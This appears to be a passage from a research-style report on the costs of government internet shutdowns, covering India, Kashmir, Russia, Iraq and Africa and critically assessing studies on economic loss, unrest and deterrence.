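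People paid by the task lose income just as quickly. The north-eastern Indian state of Meghalaya shut down the internet for four days in November 2022, and a food delivery rider there stayed at home and earned nothing on all four. A government study estimated that India had 7.7 million such app-based workers. Operators of village service centres, where people withdraw money and apply for documents, work on commission and also earned nothing while the internet was off.

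Most Indian shutdowns affect only mobile networks, but 96 percent of subscribers go online by phone, and 94 percent of fixed lines are in urban areas. A mobile-only shutdown therefore cuts off almost everyone in a village. Better-off people in cities can often keep working, which keeps the measured loss down.

Human Rights Watch and its partner interviewed more than 50 people affected by shutdowns, in six states and in Jammu and Kashmir, and more than 20 lawyers, politicians, activists and journalists. They looked for people who had suffered harm, so their interviews cannot show what share of workers lost pay. Some attendance was also lost for reasons other than a shutdown. One supervisor said her sites were often in the mountains, where there was never a signal.

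Official records could fill much of this gap. The attendance app and the ration machines record the date of each use. Comparing districts with and without a shutdown on the same day would show how many people missed a wage or a ration, and later entries would show how many later made up the loss. The Indian government holds these records but does not keep a count of shutdowns.

Researchers' choice of whom to interview also affects their findings. Mawii, Srivastava and colleagues studied social and psychological harm in India in *Kept in the Dark*, using press reports and interviews in Haryana and Kashmir. They sought out SIM card sellers, internet café owners and small businesses, whose income depends on connections, and stated that they wanted to build a case against shutdowns. Their work provides good evidence of how a café owner loses a living, but little evidence about the average resident.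 It also records people coping. One young Kashmiri said that when the authorities blocked WhatsApp, people moved to another messaging app.

Business groups' figures need the same checks as any other estimate. The chamber of commerce in Udaipur, a tourist city in Rajasthan, said that four days without mobile internet in 2022 cost businesses $48 million, or $12 million a day. The entire district, with about three million people, probably produces less than $20 million a day. The shutdown also followed a murder that raised fears of religious violence, and those fears would have kept visitors away even without the shutdown.

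### Kashmir, 2019 to 2021

The authorities restored phone calls in Kashmir long before the internet. Fixed-line internet stayed off in the Kashmir valley for about 213 days, until 4 March 2020. From January 2020 the authorities allowed mobile access to approved websites at slow 2G speeds. They restored 4G only in February 2021, after 550 days.

Children in Kashmir missed 32 months of normal schooling before their schools reopened in March 2022. The internet shutdown can explain only part of that loss. For the first seven months, restrictions on movement kept schools closed. The pandemic then closed schools throughout India from March 2020. Some pupils elsewhere took lessons online, but this was close to impossible in Kashmir, which had only 2G until 4G returned about eleven months later. This difference in access to online lessons is the clearest effect of the shutdown on schooling, and it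 was largest for families who owned a smartphone but could not afford a fixed line. Schools stayed closed for another 13 months after 4G returned.

The head of the region's private school association told Human Rights Watch that more than 100,000 children in the first eight grades were still out of school. He blamed the shutdowns for higher dropout rates, drug use and suicidal thoughts. Separating the effects of the shutdowns from those of the pandemic and the military presence would require school and health records from before 2019, and a comparison with a region that had similar troubles but a working internet.

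The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that six months of the shutdown cost $2.4 billion and nearly 500,000 jobs. The region's yearly output was roughly $23 billion, so the estimated loss is about a fifth of normal output for six months. West's average digital-economy share for developing countries, without his multiplier, would give about 5 percent. Fast Company's *How India's internet shutdowns are disrupting its economy* reports the chamber's estimate that telecommunications companies lost $480,000 to $600,000 a day. Over six months that comes to about $100 million, or 4 percent of the chamber's total. Most of the rest fell on other businesses, which the restrictions on movement also kept from working, so the $2.4 billion is better read as the cost of the whole crackdown.

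Some losses seem to have come from the internet cut itself. Kashmir Box, an online shop for local crafts and saffron, and KartFood, a delivery company, reportedly closed after the cut. A man who made online videos earned nothing for about seven months and thought he might never recover his audience, because platforms favour people who post regularly.

### Evidence of killings

A shutdown can also hide what security forces do. In 2025, Access Now documented 70 shutdowns in 21 countries that coincided with killings, torture, rape or other grave abuses. It counts an abuse only if it happened within the area and dates of a confirmed shutdown, but this overlap doesn't show that the shutdown caused the abuse. A government planning a violent crackdown may order a shutdown as part of it, and might have killed as many people with the internet on. The evidence supports little more than the UN human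 rights office's statement that the inability to report abuses quickly "seems to contribute to further violence".

The count of documented abuses can also be too low, because if a blackout succeeds in hiding a massacre, the massacre is missing from the data. The count is therefore least reliable where shutdowns have hidden the most abuse.

Footage recorded during a shutdown often survives. During the Tanzanian blackout of 2025, people filmed shootings, and activists sent the videos abroad in small batches. According to the activist Maria Sarungi, this footage became central to documenting the crackdown once the blackout ended. Mawii and colleagues describe Kashmiris who filmed clashes during a shutdown in April 2017 and uploaded the videos afterwards. In such cases the shutdown delays the evidence, and the lasting harm is any abuse that outside pressure might have prevented in the meantime,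 of which nobody has a good estimate.

### Shutdowns with no end date

Rosson and Anthonio (2026) find in *Deliberately forgotten* that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year. It draws on anonymous testimony from 2024 to 2026 that Access Now and its partners collected in places including Myanmar, Sudan and Gaza. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* adds that Tigray has faced new restrictions since its 819-day blackout. During that blackout, Kim, Anthonio and Weldemichel (2022) published accounts from fifteen Tigrayans in *15 stories from Tigray’s internet siege*. Fifteen people cannot represent a region of several million, but researchers have few other ways to gather evidence during such a long blackout.

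The effects of an indefinite shutdown are hard to measure because sales before and after can't be compared until it ends, and a baseline from several years earlier no longer reflects the economy. Even an official end date may not help, because damaged masts, slow speeds and continuing controls can keep people offline long after a government announces that service is back. An estimator therefore needs traffic measurements for each district.

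During a long shutdown, the daily economic loss shrinks as businesses that depend on the internet close or move away and have no more sales to lose. But the harm from missed schooling accumulates, because each year another class of children has no access to online lessons. Top10VPN drops social media blocks from its totals after 365 days, a rule that may suit lost sales but would be wrong for schooling.

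Annobón, an island of about 5,000 people that belongs to Equatorial Guinea, is a useful case because it was not at war. The government cut off its internet and mobile phone service on 20 July 2024 after protests against environmental damage, according to Access Now's *#KeepItOn In Annobón*. Even if the islanders produced as much as the average Equatoguinean, around $7,000 a year, a digital-economy share of 4.9 percent would put the loss at about $4,700 a day. The blackout of an entire community would therefore make up a tiny fraction of a world total of $19.7 billion.

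### Putting the harm on one scale

The simplest common measure is the number of people affected. Vodafone, a network operator that loses revenue in shutdowns, put it at around 800 million for 2025. In a headcount, someone who lost one app for an hour counts the same as someone who lost all internet access for a year. Person-days are a better measure because they include duration, so 5,000 people offline for 100 days is 500,000 person-days, but they still don't measure what each person lost.

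Economists measure harm to health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as one DALY for each year the person had left to live, and a lasting injury counts as the remaining years multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight for a lost leg is 0.1 and K. has 40 years left to live, the amputation counts as 4 DALYs. If prompt treatment would have given K. an even chance of keeping the leg, the missing ambulance accounts for 2 of those DALYs and the shell for the other 2. Estimating that chance requires medical records that a war zone rarely has.

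The natural unit for lost schooling is the school day. If 100,000 children miss 200 days of online lessons, and online lessons teach half as much as a classroom, they lose the equivalent of 10 million school days. Converting this into money requires an estimate of how schooling affects earnings. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimates that lost education could cost the children living through Sudan's war $26 billion in lifetime income. Most of that loss comes from the war, which put 80 percent of children out of school, so an estimate of the 2024 blackout's cost cannot include the $26 billion.

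A third approach is to ask people how much money they would accept to go without the internet. A researcher might offer survey participants $5, $20 or $100 to stay offline for a week, and pay some of those who actually do it so that participants have a reason to answer truthfully. This captures benefits that GDP omits, such as talking to relatives. But someone who gives up the internet alone can still get online with a neighbour's phone, which is impossible in a blackout, so the answers may be too low. Answers given in a quiet week are also a poor guide to what people would accept during a week of shelling. Some people would refuse any sum, and even one such answer makes the average meaningless, so researchers tend to report the median.

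Researchers can estimate the minimum value people place on internet access without a survey, by looking at what they give up to get back online. In November 2019, when Jammu had fixed-line internet again and the Kashmir valley did not, thousands of Kashmiris took a train they called the "Internet Express" to the town of Banihal to use its internet cafés. A traveller who gave up a day's pay of $4 and bought a ticket valued those few minutes online at more than $4. The price Iranians paid for expensive VPN data gives a minimum in the same way. This method misses people too poor to pay, however badly they needed a connection.

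### The case for and against turning it into money

Officials comparing costs tend to count a harm without a price as zero. A finance ministry that sees $83 million in lost output and a separate appendix of testimony will probably remember the $83 million. Judges also have to weigh harms measured in different units. In January 2020 India's Supreme Court endorsed proportionality as the test for restrictions on internet access, and a judge can apply that test only by comparing what people lose with what the order is meant to achieve. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights commissioner, called the damage "incalculable" in the UN's announcement of the 2022 report, but she went on to say that the costs "virtually always" exceed the hoped-for benefits, a claim that requires at least a rough calculation.

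The main objection to measuring these harms in money is that the same harm counts for less when it happens to poorer people, which is the bias the measure is supposed to correct. If half a year of lost schooling lowers later earnings by 4.5 percent, a child who would have earned $900 a year loses about $40 a year, and a child who would have earned $20,000 loses $900, although both missed the same lessons. The same problem arises when economists estimate the value of a life from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to remove a risk that is expected to kill one of them, the implied value of a life is $1 million. If poorer people can pay only $1 each, the implied value of their lives is $100,000.

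Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to losses among the poor. One common rule multiplies each dollar lost by the ratio of average income to the person's own income, so a dollar lost by someone on a tenth of the average income counts ten times. Economists can also use the same value of life for every country. Both are moral choices, so they should also publish the unweighted figures for readers who disagree.

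The UN human rights office holds that a blanket shutdown can never be justified. On that principle, putting a price on the harm is irrelevant or even harmful, because it implies that a shutdown would be acceptable if it were useful enough. A government could also offer to pay the sum and continue the shutdown. People might welcome compensation for lost wages, but money can't replace a leg or get news to a family in time that their relatives are alive.

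Putting a dollar value on harm doesn't help determine how much of it the shutdown caused, which is the weakest part of the evidence. If an estimator is unsure whether a blackout accounts for 5 percent or 50 percent of missed hospital visits, the dollar figure will be just as uncertain but look more exact. It is safer to report person-days offline, missed treatment, lost school days and unpaid wages in their own units beside the GDP estimate, each with the share that the shutdown plausibly caused. Lost wages and extra travel costs can be converted to money with little dispute. Deaths and lost schooling should stay in their own units unless a decision requires a single total, which should then be a range with the value of a life and the income weights stated beside it.

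## Weighing what a government gains and who pays

A shutdown can cost a country a lot and still look worthwhile to the government that orders it, because other people pay most of the cost. A simple rule describes the decision. A government orders a shutdown when:

expected gain > national cost × share of the cost that the government bears

The gain is what leaders want from the shutdown, such as calmer streets or a better chance of staying in office. They expect to gain less if they think the shutdown will anger the public.

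### A worked example

Suppose protests threaten the president of a country with a daily GDP of $100 million. A blackout there costs 4 percent of daily GDP, and the government collects 15 percent of GDP in tax.

1. Five days offline cost the country $20 million.
2. The treasury loses 15 percent of that in tax, or $3 million.
3. The president thinks the blackout will raise his chance of staying in office by two percentage points, and he would spend up to $500 million of public money to stay. The blackout is therefore worth $10 million to him.
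4. The $10 million gain is more than the $3 million loss, so he orders the blackout.

If the treasury had to cover the whole $20 million, he would leave the internet on. Because it covers only part, the national loss would have to exceed $67 million before he changed his mind. A loss of that size would equal 13 percent of daily GDP for each of the five days, almost as much as West's formula gives for India with its multiplier. If a campaigner proved that the blackout would cost $40 million instead of $20 million, the decision would stay the same.

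Changing the president's view of the benefit would take less. If he came to believe the blackout would improve his chances by only half a percentage point, it would be worth $2.5 million to him, less than the lost tax.

The $500 million figure is invented, and nobody can observe the real one. A ruler who expects prison or death if he loses power may set no limit on that figure. The rule also assumes that officials weigh gains against costs. Human Rights Watch and its partner found that Indian states' decisions to cut the internet were often erratic and relied on a vague idea of the threat to public order.

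### Whether shutdowns calm unrest

The effect of a shutdown on unrest is hard to measure. Officials often order shutdowns when unrest is at its worst, and the unrest would usually have died down anyway, so comparing the weeks before and after makes shutdowns look effective. Comparing places with and without a shutdown has the opposite bias, because officials choose the places with the most unrest.

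*Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller, 2024), a preliminary paper, reduces both problems by using phone signal that happens to cross district borders. When Indian authorities cut off a district, the phone towers inside it stop providing internet service, but a few long-range towers across the border can keep part of the district online. Schiller compiled a list of more than 500 shutdowns between 2012 and 2022 and looked for subdistricts that should have lost service but still had outside signal over at least half their area. He compared them with neighbouring subdistricts that did lose service, counting riots in the week before and the week after each shutdown.

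Riots declined in both groups, by an average of 0.46 per subdistrict where people still had a signal but by only 0.21 where they had lost it. Schiller attributes the difference of 0.25 riots to the shutdown. He found no significant effect on peaceful protests or armed clashes. His preferred explanation is that people keep protesting but organise less well, and disorganised crowds more easily turn violent. The general decline would explain why officials think shutdowns work, since they order one and then see fewer riots.

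Schiller's sample is small because only about one tower in a thousand has a long enough range. It contains 128 subdistricts that lost service and 102 that kept it, and it excludes Kashmir. Under his most cautious calculation, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The subdistricts that kept a signal also had 37 percent more people on average. Larger places can have more riots and therefore a larger fall in their number, which would look like an effect of the shutdown under this method. Schiller found no significant difference in riots beforehand, but the comparison covers just one week. Adding population as a control didn't change the estimate, but a fixed characteristic can't affect a before-and-after comparison of the same places.

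An earlier statistical study of India, Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), had a similar result. It found that shutdowns were much more strongly associated with increases in violent action than with increases in peaceful action. Rydzak concluded that people who cannot communicate turn to tactics that need less coordination. Some of the association may exist because officials shut down the internet where they expect violence, which is the bias Schiller tried to remove.

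The African evidence is more mixed. In *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) examined daily counts of protests and riots around shutdowns between January 2017 and May 2019, choosing countries where people were already protesting. When a shutdown came after a sustained series of demonstrations, protests generally surged or continued as before. In Ethiopia, there were as many simultaneous peaceful demonstrations in the middle of a social media block in December 2017 as at the peak before the block.

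Sudan blocked social media for 68 days from December 2018, during protests against President Omar al-Bashir. Three of the four largest surges in demonstrations came during the block, and the army removed Bashir in April 2019. Unlike in India, violence by protesters almost disappeared. Rydzak and colleagues credit organisations such as the Sudanese Professionals Association, a group of 17 unions, for this because they could keep protests disciplined. But activists could get around the block with VPNs, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of a full blackout. Rydzak and colleagues did not try to establish a statistical link, and without a comparison to similar countries that left the internet on, nobody can tell whether the protests would have grown even faster if there had been no block.

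These studies also leave out shutdowns that governments impose before anyone has started protesting, which seem most likely to work. A government may also have other aims, such as hiding what its security forces are doing. A shutdown can achieve that for a while even if it makes riots worse.

### What preventing a riot would be worth

If a shutdown did prevent a riot, the economic benefit could be large. *The Economic Costs of Religious Riots in India* (Iyer, Petrukhin and Shrivastava, 2026) found that riots reduced companies' output and employment, the number of bank branches, and lending to farmers. People also trusted state institutions less afterwards.

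In *Conflict, Economic Activities and the Internet*, Adhya (2026) estimated that Hindu-Muslim riots between 2019 and 2023 reduced night-time light, a stand-in for economic activity, by 19.6 percent in the following year. Faster mobile internet made the loss worse. Adhya argues that it spreads hateful stories about the riots, and that Hindus and Muslims then do less business with each other. This finding seems to support officials who say that cutting the internet limits the damage.

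But the study does not examine shutdowns. It measures internet speed by latency, the time data takes to travel to a server and back. Average latency was 57 milliseconds, and each millisecond of improvement deepened the loss by 1.2 to 5.1 percentage points. At that rate, a ten-millisecond improvement would add 12 to 51 points, which is hard to believe. The main estimates also imply that a riot makes a place brighter when latency is above about 78 milliseconds, so they are no guide to what happens when there is no connection at all. A shutdown of a few days may also only delay the hateful videos, which people can watch once service returns.

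Adhya used two instrumental variables to try to separate cause from coincidence. One was Hindu festivals that fall on a Friday, the Muslim day of communal prayer, because this overlap raises the risk of a riot. The other was lightning, which interferes with mobile signals. Without these instruments, the study found no significant effect of riots on light in the following year, so the result depends heavily on how well they work.

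Even a much smaller loss would outweigh the cost of a short shutdown. Suppose a riot lowers a district's annual output of $2 billion by 1 percent, or $20 million. A three-day shutdown that lowers daily output by 4 percent costs about $660,000. Counting only output, the shutdown would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the riot by more than about three percentage points. If Schiller is right that shutdowns lead to more riots, the district loses output to both the shutdown and the additional riots. For an official who is sincerely trying to prevent violence, the effect on riots therefore matters much more than the exact cost of the shutdown.

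### Who bears the cost

Small online sellers and informal workers lose income immediately and usually have no savings, insurance or second connection to fall back on. This group includes the Indian labourers and ration customers described earlier. Businesses with fixed lines are better protected. Rydzak and colleagues note that mobile users in Africa are mostly ordinary people, who are more likely to protest, while computer users are largely businesses. They suggest that governments are cutting mobile access to put pressure on protesters while keeping the economy running. Ethiopia, for example, moved from nationwide blackouts to mobile-only cuts. Keeping approved users connected also protects favoured businesses.

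Telecom operators lose revenue too, but they depend on the government for their licences, so they are poorly placed to refuse an order. In Russia, mobile data traffic fell sharply in the first half of 2026, by 40 percent in some regions, according to CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026). Operators that charge by the gigabyte would lose revenue immediately, while those with monthly contracts lose it only when customers switch to cheaper plans or cancel.

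A government that owns the operator bears this loss itself, but that doesn't seem to make it more cautious. Rydzak and colleagues cite research that links state ownership of internet providers to shutdowns at election time, and a single state-owned provider, such as Ethiopia's, seems to make shutdowns more likely. One explanation is that a government can give orders to its own company more easily than to several private ones.

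The treasury's main loss is tax revenue, but published figures for it are scarce. The loss can be roughly estimated by multiplying lost output by tax revenue as a share of GDP. Uganda collects roughly 13 percent of GDP in tax, so Top10VPN's $16 million estimate for the January 2026 election blackout implies a tax loss of about $2 million. The actual loss could be lower, because informal traders pay little tax, or higher, because governments often tax airtime and mobile data separately. The treasury also recovers some of the tax if people only postpone their purchases.

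Ministries and security forces lose even less, because their budgets, including pay for soldiers and police officers, do not depend on that week's sales. In India, state governments order more than 90 percent of shutdowns, according to Schiller, but the central government collects much of the tax and so shares the loss. An official who orders a shutdown in one district bears almost none of that loss, and is more likely to lose his job over a riot than over a week of poor local sales.

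The government's share of the cost can grow if shutdowns become frequent enough. Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) reports that Russia has had tens of thousands of mobile internet shutdowns since mid-2025, which the authorities justify as protection against Ukrainian drones. Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026) reports that they were affecting state companies by October 2026. Landlines are a cheap substitute for calls, so the switch alone doesn't mean that these companies lost much money.

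### Public support for shutdowns

An unpopular shutdown can lose a government votes or provoke more protest, even if the economic loss barely affects the treasury. In India, these risks may be small. Lokniti, a research programme at the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies in Delhi, surveyed 7,463 people aged 15 and over in 19 states. NDTV's *More People Support Internet Shutdown, Favour Surveillance* (2022) reported that 36 percent supported shutdowns to maintain law and order, 26 percent opposed them and 38 percent gave no opinion.

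Later research puts support in the same survey at 56 percent, not 36 percent. The two figures may refer to different groups or questions. Excluding people with no opinion would raise the 36 percent to 58 percent, which could explain most of the gap. It is safer to say that supporters outnumbered opponents but more than a third of people took no side. The sample also included people who did not use the internet, according to Konrad Adenauer Stiftung's *Media in India*, and they had less to lose directly from a shutdown.

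Russians have experienced shutdowns more recently. In a survey by ExtremeScan (2026), a research group, about 80 percent of respondents had experienced mobile shutdowns and nearly 70 percent reported inconvenience. But inconvenience does not always lead to opposition. In a September 2025 survey by the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, 71 percent had had trouble with mobile internet in the past month, yet about half supported internet censorship in principle and a third opposed it. That question was about dangerous websites and materials, and some people who want those blocked would still object to losing their connection.

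Signs of anger were clearer by spring 2026. After shutdowns reached Moscow in March, a poll of 1,000 teenagers aged 14 to 17, all too young to vote, found that internet restrictions made 46 percent of them angry, according to Meduza's *Total chaos* (2026). The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) also reported criticism from pro-war reporters and regional governors, who are probably harder for the Kremlin to ignore.

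The share of Russians who thought the country was moving in the right direction fell from an average of 71 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in April 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns against blaming the internet alone for this drop, since war fatigue was among the main reasons and the decline began in autumn 2025. It adds that approval ratings in a country like Russia partly measure what people are willing to say in public.

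### The 48-hour experiment

*Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India*, by Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis, tested whether supporters of shutdowns would change their minds if they had to live through one. In August 2024, the researchers paid 246 villagers in Uttar Pradesh, a large northern state, 1,000 rupees each (about $12, nearly twice the local daily wage) to give up the internet for 48 hours. Surveyors set each phone to stop using mobile data after 10 megabytes and checked it at the end. Participants answered the same questions about shutdowns before and after.

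Support rose slightly, from 83.7 to 87.4 percent, and opposition fell from 10.6 to 8.1 percent. About 19 people began supporting shutdowns and about ten stopped, a difference that chance could easily produce. The share of participants who said they were happy fell by 3 percentage points, and 27 percent described the two days offline as uncomfortable or isolating. One participant said that if the government banned the internet, it "must be for our benefit only".

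The experiment's main weakness is its sample. Only about one in ten people approached agreed to take part, and many of the others said they needed the internet for work or payments. For ethical reasons, the surveyors also excluded anyone who would need it for work during the two days, and they accepted only people with no home internet and no other connected device in the household. The experiment therefore left out the people a shutdown would hurt most. The sample was 93 percent male and almost entirely Hindu, and participants' initial support for shutdowns was far above the national figure.

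Anyone who turned down the money because they needed the connection valued two days online at more than $12, in a country (India) where GDP per person is only about $7 a day. Some people must have refused for other reasons, such as distrust of the surveyors, so the refusals cannot be used to calculate an average value.

The experience also differed considerably from a real shutdown. Participants knew when it would end and could go back online in an emergency. Everyone around them was still connected, so shops could take digital payments. Garimella and colleagues had planned a full week offline but found it impractical. In 2023, 41 percent of India's shutdowns lasted five days or more.

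The experiment also had no control group that stayed online, so it can't show how many people would have changed their answers over two days anyway. Garimella and colleagues report that support rose by 12 percentage points among supporters of the ruling party, the BJP, and by only one point among everyone else. The percentages in that comparison fit a group of 58 BJP supporters, or 24 percent of the sample, but the text gives their share as 65 percent. The party result is best ignored until someone resolves this discrepancy.

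The experiment supports only the conclusion that two days offline did not turn men against shutdowns when they could easily manage without the internet. A survey after a real shutdown could reach the people the experiment missed. Researchers could interview residents in places that lost service and in neighbouring places that kept a signal from Schiller's long-range towers outside the district. Nobody would have to volunteer to go offline, so the sample could include the shopkeepers and app-based workers who depend on the internet most.

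## Testing whether cost has deterred governments

Access Now's annual count of shutdowns has more than quadrupled since 2016. If cost restrained governments, shutdowns should have become rarer as economies came to depend more on the internet. The table gives Access Now's first published count for each year beside Top10VPN's estimates of the worldwide cost, which begin in 2019.

| Year | Shutdowns, first published count | Cost, $ billion |
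|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75 | |
| 2017 | 106 | |
| 2018 | 196 | |
| 2019 | 213 | 8.07 |
| 2020 | 155 | 4.01 |
| 2021 | 182 | 5.62 |
| 2022 | 187 | 24.61 |
| 2023 | 283 | 9.13 |
| 2024 | 296 | 7.69 |
| 2025 | 313 | 19.7 |

The number of shutdowns and their estimated cost hardly move together. Between 2022 and 2023 the number rose by half, while the estimated cost fell by 63 percent, mainly because Russia's social media bans passed Top10VPN's 365-day limit. In 2025 Access Now recorded shutdowns in 52 countries, seven of which had never appeared in its records.

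### What the counts leave out

No tracker records the shutdowns that governments consider and reject as too expensive. Suppose governments shut down the internet during 50 of 100 tense elections and protests in one year, and during 80 of 200 some years later. The count has risen by 60 percent, but governments have become more reluctant, because the rate has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. At the old rate there would have been 100 shutdowns, so something deterred governments from ordering another 20, which no tracker would show.

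Better monitoring also raises the count. When the Internet Society audited its records back to 2019, it found weaker evidence for the older shutdowns, because fewer measurement tools existed then and some of the data those tools collected have since disappeared. Researchers can now measure outages in a single province, which used to be very difficult. Access Now also revises its counts for past years, and has raised 2023 from 283 to 289 and 2024 from 296 to 304. The 2025 count is therefore 6 percent higher than the first published figure for 2024, but only 3 percent higher than the revised one.

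Counting rules can make a larger difference than either. Access Now reported 51 exam shutdowns in Iraq between late May and mid-September 2025, but the country list in Access Now (2026) shows only seven Iraqi shutdowns for the whole year, because the group counts all the cuts scheduled for an exam season as one shutdown. Listing the Iraqi cuts separately would add at least 44 to the world total, nearly five times the increase in that total from the revised 2024 figure. Access Now's *Tell governments* (2026) lists 11 exam shutdowns in six Middle Eastern and African countries in 2025, while the Internet Society lists 59 in all. In Russia, the authorities imposed hundreds or thousands of disruptions that year, and Access Now has so far logged 17 inside the country.

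Of the 313 shutdowns counted for 2025, 54 were already under way when the year began, so at most 259 were new decisions. Armed conflict accounts for 125 of the total, and Myanmar alone had 95. Lost sales are unlikely to deter an army trying to win a war, so a test of deterrence should look at wartime shutdowns separately. A single total also combines opposite trends. In the Internet Society's records, protest shutdowns fell from 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024, while exam shutdowns rose from 17 to 85.

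A better measure is how often governments ordered a shutdown during elections and protests where one was likely. Researchers would have to judge that likelihood from facts known beforehand, such as a close race, earlier violence or a government's past shutdowns. If they picked only the events that turned out to be tense enough for a shutdown, the rate would always look high.

Two studies give rough shutdown rates for African elections. Freyburg and Garbe (2018), in *Blocking the Bottleneck*, found shutdowns at 10 of the 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016, or 30 percent. Garbe (2023) puts the share at one-third for 2015 to 2020. Both count blocks on particular websites as well as blackouts. The rate did not fall even though internet use was growing quickly, which is some evidence against deterrence. But the periods overlap by two years, and with only 33 elections,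 one government's decision changes the rate by three percentage points.

The trend after 2020 is unclear. The Internet Society recorded a decline in shutdowns in sub-Saharan Africa between 2019 and 2025, but this could also be because fewer countries held contested elections. Tanzania and Uganda, two of the region's larger economies, both imposed national blackouts at their most recent elections.

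### Which governments shut down the internet

*The Dictators' Digital Dilemma* (Howard, Agarwal and Hussain, 2011), one of the first cross-country studies, argued that authoritarian governments "cannot block Internet access for extended periods" because of the harm to the economy and pressure from abroad. It compiled 606 incidents of government interference with digital networks in 99 countries since 1995. Authoritarian governments were responsible for 52 percent of them and democracies for 39 percent.

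They did not report testing that claim, and their data are poorly suited to testing it. Many of the incidents were arrests of bloggers or blocks on single websites, which cost an economy almost nothing. In the earliest incident, in 1995, German prosecutors asked the online service CompuServe to block sexual material. CompuServe could not restrict access for only its 220,000 German subscribers, so it removed 200 discussion groups for all 4 million subscribers worldwide.

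Later events have weakened the claim. Iran's second shutdown of 2026 lasted 88 days, and the longest national shutdown in the Internet Society's records for 2019 to 2025 lasted 102 days. Most national shutdowns end within a day, which fits the claim, but many of those are exam shutdowns that officials schedule for a few hours.

Howard and colleagues also argued that a ruler who cuts the network must be willing to disable part of his own security apparatus. Egypt's shutdown in 2011 crippled government agencies. The risk of such disruption may restrain a government more than lost sales do, though the government can reduce it by keeping selected users online.

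Freyburg and Garbe studied shutdowns at the 33 African elections using qualitative comparative analysis, which finds combinations of yes-or-no conditions that always accompany an outcome. Their conditions were whether the country was an autocracy, whether people outside the government used violence around the election, and whether the state owned most of at least one internet provider.

Autocracies that owned a provider had a shutdown at all six of their elections, violent or not. The other four shutdowns happened at violent elections where the state owned no provider. None of the 14 elections in democracies that owned a provider had a shutdown. Ownership, regime type and violence together fit the outcomes perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the three conditions give eight combinations and some of them cover very few elections. The data also need checking before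 reuse, since one published table lists shutdowns in Ghana and Djibouti while the results place them in Equatorial Guinea and the Republic of Congo.

The Internet Society compared countries that had never had a recorded shutdown. Between 2020 and 2025, their chance of having a first one in a given year was 9.5 percent if a country on their land border had one the year before, and about 1 percent otherwise. This may be because governments learned from their neighbours that the cost was bearable, or because neighbouring countries share wars, unrest and election seasons, which the comparison does not control for.

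None of these three studies includes income or dependence on the internet, so none tests deterrence directly. Simply comparing rich and poor countries would not test it either. Rich countries lose more money from a shutdown and few of them order one, but most are also democracies with independent courts, which could also explain why they rarely do.

Even among similar countries, digital dependence increases both the cost of a shutdown and what the government gains from it. If twice as many people shop through WhatsApp, roughly twice as many can also use it to organise a march. The stronger motive for a shutdown could then hide a real deterrent effect of higher cost. A good test would need a change in cost alone. Researchers could compare government responses to protests of similar size before and after mobile payments spread, in places where social media use was already high. They could also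 study governments that have moved tax filing and salary payments online, since a blackout then interrupts the state's own income and work.

### Iraq's exam shutdowns

Few records exist of a ministry refusing a shutdown, but Iraq's communications ministry did so in May 2023, when it turned down the education ministry's request to cut the internet during school-leaving exams (Kurdistan 24, *Iraq's communication ministry refuses to enforce internet blackout for final exams*). The education ministry then went to the cabinet, which approved the shutdown. Iraq had a record 42 shutdowns that year, according to the Internet Society.

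In Iraq, as in Egypt in 2011, the ministry that best understood the network did not make the decision. Iraq's communications ministry carried out the cabinet's orders but kept objecting. 964media's *Iraqi government orders temporary internet shutdown* (2023) reports that when the ministry announced internet cuts from 4 to 7 a.m. for twelve days that September, it asked the education ministry to find another way to protect exam questions. According to the Internet Society (2025), Iraq had imposed more than 100 further exam shutdowns by May 2025.

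The cuts have become shorter. 964media's *90-minute internet shutdown approved for exams as new minister proposes alternatives* reports that in May 2026 the cabinet approved a 90-minute cut each exam morning, while the new communications minister, Mustafa Sanad, proposed a digital system for generating exam questions that would make shutdowns unnecessary. The Internet Society (2026) recorded 50-minute cuts for the second round of exams, which ran until 12 September.

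It is hard to tell how much cost contributed. The #KeepItOn coalition had written to the prime minister about the economic damage, but its letter also argued that the cuts violated human rights and that there was no evidence they reduced cheating. Shafaq News' *Iraq's reduced internet shutdown during exams sparks debate over effectiveness* (2026) quotes experts who said that questions leak from inside official institutions, which no shutdown can prevent, and officials who accept that argument have a reason to stop the shutdowns regardless of cost.

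The shorter shutdowns also save little money. At the NetLoss estimate of $4.2 million for a full day, shortening a shutdown from 90 minutes to 50 saves about $117,000 each exam morning. NetLoss figures are probably too low, but if the digital economy is 4.9 percent of the Iraqi GDP implied by West's estimate, the saving is still only about $830,000. Both calculations treat the hour around dawn like any other, even though most businesses are closed then.

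### India's decline

India's share of the world's recorded shutdowns was 37 percent in 2016, 63 percent in 2020, 41 percent in 2022 and 21 percent in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026). The share fell after 2020 partly because shutdowns increased elsewhere, especially in Myanmar. But the number of Indian shutdowns also fell, from 116 in 2023 to 84 in 2024 and 65 in 2025.

The reasons for the shutdowns suggest that the decline did not happen in situations where officials weigh lost business against public order, so it is probably not good evidence of deterrence. Protests prompted 8 percent of Indian shutdowns in 2021 and 47 percent, or about 31 shutdowns, in 2025. For 8 percent to equal 31 shutdowns, India would have needed more than 380 in 2021, about twice Access Now's total for the whole world that year. Shutdowns over protests must therefore have increased, and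 those over communal violence, whose share rose from 6 to 24 percent, almost certainly did too.

The decline came from other kinds of shutdown. Jammu and Kashmir had just over half of India's shutdowns between 2016 and 2025, so a change in security policy there could lower the national count even if officials elsewhere were no more cautious. Nobody has published the number of Indian protests at which a shutdown was likely, so the rate per protest may still have fallen.

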